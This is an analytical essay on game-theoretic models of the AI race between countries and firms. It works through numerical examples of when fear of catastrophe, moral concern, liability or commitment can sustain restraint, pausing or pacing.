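| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff at *c* = 10 | Payoff at *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |

At *c* = 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. At *c* = 30, it is better only if the rival accelerates too.

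Restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large *c* is, because the country suffers *c* either way. This can matter even more in a race already under way, where the prospect of a shared catastrophe may not slow anyone down. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In the example, restraint would become the best reply to an accelerating rival if the second country's acceleration added more than 20 to *c*.

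Moral concern can help raise *c* above the threshold of 20. Suppose a country's own losses account for a *c* of 10, and the harm to the rest of the world is 1,000 in the same units. A concern weight of just over 0.01 on that harm raises *c* above 20. Concern for the rival's payoff makes losing the race less bad and also adds the rival's share of the harm. With a weight *a* on the rival's payoff, the condition for a coordination game becomes (1 + *a*)*c* > (1 − *a*) × 20. At *c* = 10, *a* must be above 1/3.

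Ordinary income can also give countries a reason for restraint. In a second version of the game, the countries earn something in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and *c* is 10, mutual restraint is an equilibrium among fixed strategies as long as Baseline earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. A modeller who sees both countries hold back therefore can't conclude that *c* is above 20. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines restraint sustained over time.

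### Can self-interest alone support a pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, can serve a country's own interests. Their preprint, which has not gone through peer review, uses four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
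- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse a country finds its rival's safe success than its own, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be, where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the capability gap less decisive.

A country's payoff is therefore 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. A country that races gains speed but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a risk that pausing avoids. When the countries are equal and σ is 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

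Roussel and colleagues find four regions. In "Preemption", racing by both is the only equilibrium. In "Trust", the countries could settle on either a joint pause or a race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Their formulas give these results for *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal countries | Frontrunner leads by 0.2 |
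|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For equal countries, the boundaries are at about 1.6 and 8.9. A clear lead can remove the trust problem. At *C* = 5, the frontrunner would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard prefers to pause if the frontrunner does. A smaller winner's advantage also helps, lowering the boundaries for equal countries to about 0.8 and 5.9 at *W* = 0.7.

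In this model, unlike in the RAND game, a country may pause even if its rival races, provided it considers a catastrophe bad enough. The winner's precautions determine the risk, so a country that pauses and still wins prevents a catastrophe. If the two countries are equal, one that pauses while the other races still has an 18% chance of winning safely, which cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

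Roussel and colleagues present a cost above 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but this only changes the scale. Enmity on the earlier model's scale is *W*/(1 + *C*), which puts the boundaries for equal countries at about 0.39 and 0.10. The new regions must come from other changes, such as limiting countries to two choices.

Two of the model's labels are also misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the countries always wins in their formulas, so σ measures luck. When both countries pause, one of them still wins the race safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to an agreement to finish carefully than to a lasting ban, which would deny both countries the prize.

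Other researchers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous: that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that states put survival first. It calls the situation a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, which would mean a smaller *A* − *B* in the RAND game. Dung also co-authored the preprint by Roussel and colleagues, so these arguments are not fully independent.

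In a second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but a one-shot prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could then create conditions for cooperation. Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues about the effect of a shared catastrophe but not about repeated play, which can help sustain restraint in their model.

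### What moral concern adds

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, presents the preprint team's argument and insists that it is not a moral appeal. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as well as its rival, so even a selfish government has reason to fear one. This is a sound argument that restraint doesn't require altruism, but *C*, like enmity, doesn't separate selfish fear from moral concern.

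Roussel and colleagues' evidence for a rising *C* also mixes national interest with wider concern. They cite the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, a poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the creation of government safety institutes. People who fear human extinction may be thinking of much more than their country's interests, and public worry doesn't show how much a government would give up to reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues concede that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

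Moral concern can make restraint more robust even when selfish fear has already produced a coordination game. In a simpler game, each country gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the rival races. The expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*) from pausing and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* from racing, so pausing is best only if *q* is at most 1/2. Two governments that both prefer a joint pause will still race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to race.

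In the RAND example, a country will hold back only if the chance that its rival accelerates is at most 1 − 20/*c*. This limit is 1/3 when *c* = 30, rises to 2/3 if moral concern adds another 30 to *c*, and reaches 90% at *c* = 200. Moral concern therefore lets a country hold back despite greater distrust of its rival, but in this game no finite amount of concern makes it hold back if it is certain that the rival will race.

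A country's decision can depend on its rival's values as well as its own. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the United States may focus more on developing the most advanced models and China more on spreading AI through its economy. Suppose China values being first only 40 more than being second, which lowers its threshold to 10, while the American threshold remains 20. If *c* is 15 for both, the United States accelerates whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it accelerates in response.

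Governments may also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be but disagree on how likely it is. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, and the speed advantage shrank in proportion, as the model requires, equal countries would need a *C* of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 for a joint pause to be stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

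### How a few committed racers can start a general race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that doubt about a rival's values can make a race certain even when both countries would almost certainly prefer to avoid it. Each country chooses whether to build new weapons, and only the country itself knows its cost of building, *k*. This cost can include moral reluctance. Its payoffs are:

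| Own choice | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −*k* | µ − *k* |
| Do not build | −*d* | 0 |

Here *d* is the loss from being the only unarmed country, and µ (unrelated to the µ in the earlier models) is the gain from being the only armed one. A country with *k* below µ is a committed racer, which builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Baliga and Sjöström assume that every possible *k* is below *d*, so any country would build if it were sure its rival would.

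Suppose *d* is 10, µ is 0.4, and each country's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 5% of possible rivals are committed racers. But a country facing a 5% chance that its rival will build does better by building if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88, which is true of 11% of possible countries. When that chance rises to 11%, countries with costs up to about 1.46 build, which is 18% of them. Repeating the calculation gives 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Every country then builds, although 95% of them would have preferred that nobody did.

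Building spreads to every country if *F*(*k*) × *d* ≥ *k* at every possible cost *k*, where *F*(*k*) is the share of countries with costs of *k* or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. If it holds, the only equilibrium for any µ above zero is one in which every country builds, however rare the committed racers are. If it fails and µ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries hold back.

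The condition can fail when few countries have costs just above those of the committed racers. Suppose 5% are still committed but all the rest have costs between 4 and 8. With a 5% chance of facing a racer, only countries with costs below 0.88 would build. Only the committed racers have costs that low, so building spreads no further. A safety-minded country therefore has reason to worry about moderately concerned rivals as well as reckless ones, because moderates who build out of fear give others more reason to build.

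The spread can also stop if all countries are more reluctant to build. If we double every cost in the first example, so that costs range from 0 to 16, only about 6% of countries build. This case falls outside the assumptions of Baliga and Sjöström, because some countries now have costs above *d* and would not build even against a rival that is certain to race.

Their condition doesn't transfer directly to the RAND game, where a country's fear of catastrophe counts against acceleration only if the rival holds back. But the same step-by-step reasoning works if *c* is private. With the earlier numbers, the spread stops before it reaches everyone if at least half of possible rivals have a *c* of 40 or more, or at least a tenth have a *c* of 200 or more. So a small group with very strong concern can stop the spread, provided countries know how common such concern is.

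### What communication can do

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which unenforceable messages help countries avoid a race, even though every country wants its rival to disarm and will say whatever achieves that. They also show that the race would still be certain if tough countries admitted to being tough and peaceful ones said they were peaceful.

In this equilibrium, countries with the lowest and highest costs send a friendly message ("Dove"), and those in between send a hostile one ("Hawk"). If both say Hawk, neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both say Dove, high-cost countries hold back and low-cost ones build. The countries in between choose Hawk because they care most about matching their rival's action, and a Hawk message removes any doubt about what the rival will do once both messages are sent. This also breaks the chain of fear, because peaceful countries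 no longer have to worry that a rival who says Dove is moderately tough.

With costs between 0 and 8, *d* = 10 and µ = 0.4, solving the equations gives a 44% chance that neither country builds if they can communicate, compared with zero if they can't. The chance rises to about 73% if µ is 0.04, meaning only 0.5% of countries are committed racers, and approaches 100% as committed racers become rarer. But ignoring all messages is also an equilibrium, so being able to communicate doesn't guarantee any improvement.

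Governments can also use friendly messages to deceive. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, Hitler signed the 1935 naval agreement that limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's, but did not intend to respect it. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, may both have been sincere about restraint in the 1963 test ban treaty. In a true prisoner's dilemma, talk alone cannot prevent a race, because each side would race even if it believed the other's promise to hold back. At *c* = 10 in the RAND example, a government that wanted restraint would therefore have to change the payoffs or make the agreement enforceable.

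Above the threshold, reliable information about values or conduct can be enough. Abraham and colleagues recommend letting each country verify that the other is holding back. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, the fear cannot spread if everyone knows one country's preferences. In the first weapons example, everyone would only need to know that one country's cost was at least 0.88. That country could then hold back despite the 5% chance of facing a committed racer, and any rival that wasn't committed would have no reason to build.

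## Two models in which a shared catastrophe does not stop the race

In the race-or-pause games, two countries could both hold back if they feared a catastrophe enough and each trusted the other to do the same. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect whether a country deploys its system. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a related conclusion about companies, which may race even for a prize they expect to have negative value.

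### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan models preemption, which means acting early only because a rival would otherwise act first. Two countries compete to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* its system causes a catastrophe, which costs each country *D*. Otherwise the system yields a prize *V*, and the other country, the follower, gets a share *S* of it. Tan expects *S* to be close to zero because the leader would dominate the follower economically and militarily. The payoffs are:

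leader: (1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*

follower: *S*(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*

A country wants to deploy first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a catastrophe, *pD*, so it cancels out, leaving the condition (1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)*V* > *I*, which doesn't contain *D*.

The numbers in this example are not from Tan. The chance of disaster is 0.2, the prize is 10, deploying costs 1, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing.

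| Outcome | Expected prize | Cost of deploying | Expected loss from catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player deploys first | 8 | −1 | −20 | −13 |
| The rival deploys first | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who expects the rival to deploy would rather have −13 than −20, so it tries to deploy first. The rival reasons the same way, although both would prefer that nobody deployed. If *D* were 1,000, the player would compare −193 with −200 and make the same choice, because deploying first would still be better by 7.

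Moral concern for the rest of the world doesn't change this, since it only makes *D* larger. Concern for the rival reduces the advantage of deploying, but removes it only if the player cares about its rival as much as itself. If the player gives the rival's payoff a weight of 1/2, deploying is worth −13 − 10 = −23 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20 − 6.5 = −26.5, so the advantage falls from 7 to 3.5.

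### The "suicide region"

Tan compares two thresholds for the value of the prize. Above the first, a country would rather lead than follow. Above the second, the leader expects to gain from deploying, after counting its own losses in a catastrophe. In the example, these thresholds are 1.25 and 26.25. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region, where a country deploys although it expects to lose by deploying.

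Only the second threshold depends on *D*. If *D* rises from 100 to 1,000, the second threshold rises from 26.25 to 251.25, while the first stays at 1.25. The suicide region therefore widens as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) Countries still deploy at the same values of the prize, but deploying is now a bad bet at more of those values.

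Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, both sides survive if neither strikes first, so an attacker has to weigh the risks of a strike against the safety of waiting. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only for a prize above 26.25, and that threshold would rise with *D*. A country that waits in Tan's AGI race is not safe, because the rival's system could destroy it too.

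### A rival who would deploy anyway

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Tan defends this omission by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun, whereas Abraham and colleagues at RAND treat the rival's acceleration as a choice.

We can put all three outcomes into one game. Suppose that if both players rush, each has an even chance of deploying first, and only the one that succeeds pays the cost. The type of game then depends on the prize:

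| Prize | Only the player rushes | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | Neither rushes | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −13 | −20 | −16.5 | 0 | Coordination game |
| 30 | 3 | −20 | −8.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 27 | −20 | 3.5 | 0 | Rushing is best, and both gain from it |

A prize of 10 is inside the suicide region, where the game is always a coordination game. So at every prize for which Tan predicts a ruinous race, two countries that trusted each other could keep to a joint pause. A larger *D* widens that range of prizes, just as a larger catastrophe cost turned the RAND game from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

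*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe must be for a joint pause to be stable when deployment itself is free. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable once the risk exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be.

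As in the RAND game, the decision also depends on how far a country distrusts its rival. *D* cancels out only if the country is certain that its rival will deploy. Suppose it can deploy now for a payoff of −13, or hold back and face a probability *q* that the rival deploys, for an expected payoff of −20*q*. It deploys only if *q* is above 65%. That threshold rises to 96.5% if *D* is 1,000 and to 99.65% if *D* is 10,000.

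Whether a rival would continue even if the other firm stopped may also depend on what it can see. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning money from its technology, but its rival can reduce those earnings by continuing.

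At first the firms keep going because progress is profitable and fairly safe. Eventually they reach a point where the growth in a firm's profits from further progress no longer makes up for the added risk of losing them, even if its rival stood still. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond this point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. A firm that also counted the harm to other people would reach the point sooner if its rival stood still, because it would weigh the same profits against a larger loss.

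The result changes if firms learn of each other's decisions very slowly. There are then equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of suspicion, the firms might either stop at once or continue until disaster occurs.

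Tan sees both benefits and dangers in monitoring. If a leader can confirm that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it can take its time over safety. But a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

### Unequal danger and extra precautions

The catastrophe also stops cancelling out if one country's system is more dangerous than the other's. Suppose the player puts its own risk at 20% and the rival's at 30%. The expected loss from letting the rival deploy is then 30 instead of 20, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 7 to 17. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the most worried player has the most reason to hurry. This player would deploy even if the prize were worthless, because a payoff of −21 is better than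 −30. If the rival also believes its own system is the safer one, both will hurry for the sake of safety, although at most one of them is right.

The same formula can favour restraint, a case Tan doesn't discuss. If the rival's risk is only 10%, a player with a *D* of 100 would stand aside, because letting the rival deploy is worth −10 and deploying first is worth −13. A player with a *D* below 70 would still try to win, because it would care more about the prize than about the extra danger.

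Tan's countries also can't choose how much to invest in safety. Tan assumes that time spent on research makes a system safer, but leaves safety investment to a separate paper. Suppose the player could take a precaution that cut its own risk from 20% to 15%, at the price of some chance that the rival deployed first. It would accept the following chances of losing the lead:

| Cost of catastrophe, *D* | Highest acceptable chance of losing the lead |
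|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

All three players would deploy rather than give way to an equally dangerous rival, but the most concerned one would take far greater precautions first. Tan's result applies to the decision to deploy when the level of risk is already fixed, so it doesn't show that concern has no effect on the danger of a race.

### Minding the outcome or minding being the cause

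So far, each player has minded a catastrophe equally, no matter who caused it. A cost *R* that falls only on the player who causes the catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because it lowers the leader's payoff but not the follower's. In the example, it reduces the advantage of deploying first from 7 to 7 − 0.2*R*, so the player lets the rival deploy once *R* exceeds 35. At *R* = 50, deploying is worth −23 and letting the rival deploy is still worth −20.

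*R* could be a fine, a loss of reputation, or a moral reluctance to cause the harm oneself. The next table compares a player who minds any catastrophe (*D* = 100, *R* = 0) with one who minds only causing it (*D* = 0, *R* = 50). Each has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it deploys. The figures are the advantage of deploying first over letting the rival deploy first.

| Rival's chance of causing a catastrophe | Player who minds any catastrophe | Player who minds only causing it |
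|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 (stands aside) | −3 (stands aside) |
| 20% | 7 (deploys) | −3 (stands aside) |
| 30% | 17 (deploys) | −3 (stands aside) |

When the rival is at least as dangerous as the developer, the two motives lead to opposite choices, as in the earlier example of deciding whether to join a race. Standing aside for the most dangerous rival raises the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 30%.

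This difference lets modellers tell the two motives apart. Learning that a rival has become safer or more reckless can change the first player's decision but not the second's. Many developers probably have both motives. A player with a *D* of 100 who faced the most dangerous rival would need an *R* above 85 to stand aside, because its fear of the outcome would push it to deploy.

The distinction also affects what we can learn from behaviour. Suppose a company deploys a risky system when an equally dangerous rival would certainly have deployed otherwise. With the numbers in the example, we could infer that the company's *R* was at most 35, but nothing about its *D*, because it would have deployed however much or little it cared about the catastrophe.

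### Liability, shared prizes and warning shots

Tan proposes creating a cost like *R* by law. A developer would have to post capital in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account before deploying AGI, and would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe because nobody could collect it after an extinction.

Under Tan's "double liability rule", the liability should equal 2*D*, or 200 in the example. That would raise the threshold for deploying to a prize of 51.25, where the prize covers both countries' expected losses. A liability of just over 35 would be enough to deter deployment at a prize of 10. Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks the mechanism would work best for disasters that people would survive. Smaller liabilities would still raise the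 threshold.

In Tan's equations, the developer loses the bond only if a catastrophe happens, whereas under the proposal an uncertified developer loses it either way. Under the proposal's terms, a bond of just over 7 would deter deployment in the example. This makes the idea more practical than the formula suggests, although a regulator would still need the power to make both countries pay.

Tan also suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, like the one Bova and colleagues added to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In the example, neither player would want to deploy first if the follower's share were above about 44%. Under Tan's formula, the share must be about 49% to allow deployment only when the two countries together gain from it, and the required share approaches half as *D* grows.

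Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, though many people hope it would serve as a warning shot and lead countries to cooperate. The disasters Tan has in mind include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. A higher estimate of *D* doesn't change the advantage of deploying first, and it increases the saviour premium for players who consider themselves safer than their rivals. A higher estimate of *p* would do little to slow the race either. In the example, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 90% before the expected prize fell below the cost of deploying. Tan thinks a warning shot would work only if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize.

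This prediction again depends on the player being certain that its rival will deploy. A player who thinks its rival has a 90% chance of deploying will deploy if *D* is 100 and hold back if *D* is 1,000. A warning shot that raised its estimate of *D* from 100 to 1,000 would therefore stop it from deploying, without any change in the law. The player might also become less sure that the rival would deploy, because the rival would have seen the same disaster.

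### Racing for a prize of negative value

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn developed the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* to study companies and the structure of the AI industry. The firms split limited resources between speed and safety, and they favour speed more when the industry is more divided. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

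In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off, but they race anyway. For illustration, suppose the prize is 10 and every firm loses 30 if doom occurs. If two firms compete and the risk of doom is 10%, the winner's expected payoff is 9 − 3 = 6. If five firms compete and the risk is 30%, it is 7 − 9 = −2. But a firm that drops out has an expected payoff of −9 if another firm achieves AGI, so it would rather achieve AGI itself and expect −2.

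Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was still in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

As in Tan's model, greater fear of doom may not make a firm leave the race. If doom meant a loss of 90 instead of 30 for each of the five firms, winning would be worth −20 and losing to an equally dangerous rival −27, so the gap would still be 7. Continued investment is therefore poor evidence that a company expects AGI to turn out well, even by its own standards.

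Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms can put more into safety as well as capabilities. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests that policymakers could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

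### When players fear destruction more than they want to win

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier studied a race in which players can restrict their technology as tightly as they like. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Each player gets −1 in a catastrophe; otherwise, it gets *v* if it wins and 0 if it loses. A small *v* means the player fears destruction much more than it wants to win.

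The danger also depends on how strongly the contest favours the more powerful technology, which Polborn measures with a number α. At α = 3, a technology that is 10% more powerful than its only rival wins about 57% of the time. At α = 30, it wins about 95% of the time. When risk rises in proportion to the technology's power, the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium among *N* players is:

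1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)α*v*)]

The formula gives these results, provided the technology can become that dangerous:

| Value of winning, *v* | Two players, α = 3 | Two players, α = 30 | Five players, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 42% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 6.9% | 4.6% |

With *v* at 0.1, players consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, yet two players in a decisive contest accept a 42% chance of one. Greater fear of catastrophe lowers the risk in this model, because a player who loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's adds to the total danger. If players consider a catastrophe a hundred times as bad as winning is good, the risk falls to 6.9%. But for any *v* above zero, all players drop their restrictions entirely if the contest is decisive enough.

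Tan's cancellation also occurs here when another player is reckless. A player who is already more careful than its rival can't lower the total risk by taking more care, and doing so reduces its own chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium where they don't randomise, and the player with the highest *v* determines how loose those restrictions can be. For the same reason, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to take no precautions. These results assume that players mind a catastrophe equally whoever causes it. A player who minded more when it was the cause would have a reason to be more careful than its rival.

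A player with a *v* of exactly zero also has no reason to match a reckless rival. Polborn sees this attitude in how Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, first reacted to the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the oceans. Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. He later decided to go ahead unless the calculated chance was more than about three in a million. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the calculation could rest on the wrong physics.

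Polborn's two papers reach different conclusions about how the number of competitors affects danger. In the 2025 model, two players are the worst case as long as *v* is at most 1, because a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide a contest among many. In the 2026 model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, more firms mean more danger. Restrictions in the earlier model have no drawback apart from their effect on the contest, while firms in the later one must draw on a limited pool of resources for safety. Whether mergers are predicted to make AI development safer therefore depends on what companies must give up for safety, as well as on how much they care about it.

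### Commitment and a cautious public competitor

Tan concludes that voluntary coordination isn't enough and that governments have to change the payoffs. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about commitment. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Because firms may find it difficult to slow down alone, they also have a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

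Commitment can also work with Tan's payoffs. If one player could prove that it would never deploy, then at a prize of 10 the other would hold back, because deploying would yield −13 and holding back 0. At a prize of 30, the other player would deploy, for a payoff of 3. One player's commitment is enough to prevent deployment inside the suicide region, where the leader expects to lose by deploying, but not at prizes above that region.

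*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that a cautious public competitor can improve welfare in some circumstances. UChicago Harris describes this competitor as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful.

The effect of such a project could depend on how much the private firms cared about a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a player with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe stood aside for a rival with a 10% risk if the player's own *D* was above 70, and otherwise tried to win. A firm could therefore care enough to give way to a safer competitor, even if the same level of concern would not affect its behaviour against an equally dangerous one.

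## Cooperating against Catastrophe: when profit alone supports pacing

In Tan's model, the loss from a shared catastrophe cancels out, so it doesn't deter a country from deploying. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh found that danger can hold developers back even if they care only about profit. They published their model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies were calling for pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work. In the model, each firm can change speed at any time, see what its rival is doing and respond.

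### A race against a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't change. If *g* is 0.5, safety work takes two years to match one year of racing.

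The risk depends on the more advanced firm's capability. There is no danger while that capability is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate per year at which disaster strikes if it hasn't already, stays constant or rises as capability moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

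A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and does nothing else to them. Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. (This α is unrelated to those in the earlier models.) Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. The yearly growth rate is α − β if both race and *g*(α − β) if both pace. The firms discount future profits at a yearly rate *r*, which must exceed α − β for their total discounted profit to be finite.

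Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. Each firm's expected future profits, measured in years of current profit, are then worth:

both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

both pace: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

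Suppose α − β is 0.04, *g* is 0.5, *r* is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. (The numbers in this example and its variations are not from Fudenberg and Koh.) Racing is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of current profit, and pacing is worth 1/0.03 = 33.3. These firms would rather race, even though racing gives them a 39% chance of disaster within 50 years. If the hazard rate λ were 0.02, racing and pacing would be worth the same.

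### Why comparing joint payoffs is not enough

A firm chooses only its own speed, so it can't pick the better of the two joint outcomes by itself. Fudenberg and Koh examine two profiles, each a complete plan of action for both firms. In the racing profile, both firms always race. In the pacing profile, firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold if they are below it, then follow it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it always races, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to hold at the threshold while its rival catches up or to race a little further first.

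A profile counts as an equilibrium here only if neither firm could gain by departing from it, whatever combination of capabilities and safety they start from. To find the equilibria in the example, we also need separate values for α and β, so we set α = 0.10 and β = 0.06.

A firm that slows from racing to pacing gives up (1 − *g*)α, or 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows down too, it gets back (1 − *g*)β, or 3 points. Slowing down together therefore costs 2 points of growth a year, and slowing down alone costs 5. This produces three regions:

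- With a hazard below 2%, the racing profile is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps equal firms pacing forever. Either firm could break away and earn at least as much as it would from joint racing, because its rival can't go faster than full speed.
- With a hazard from 2% to 5%, both profiles are equilibria. Each firm is willing to pace if its rival will do the same, but racing is best against a rival that always races.
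- With a hazard above 5%, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile isn't. A leader at the threshold would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at exactly the cut-off found by comparing joint payoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β). But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α. At a hazard of 3%, each firm gets 33.3 if both pace and only 25 if both race, but both will still race if each expects the other to. The higher hazard makes the race resemble the coordination games between countries, where the outcome depends on trust.

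The pacing profile doesn't always lead to pacing either. If two equal firms are already above the threshold, pausing means giving up growth while their existing systems remain dangerous, so the further behind safety work is, the less reason profit gives them to pause. At a hazard of 3%, they would pause if safety could catch up within about 6.4 years, but would race forever if it needed longer.

Firms that cooperate for profit can also cooperate to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when a constant hazard lies between the two cut-offs and *r* + λ is below α, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each keeps to the arrangement because the other would otherwise race forever. The example meets the second condition at a hazard of 3%, since 0.05 + 0.03 is less than 0.10.

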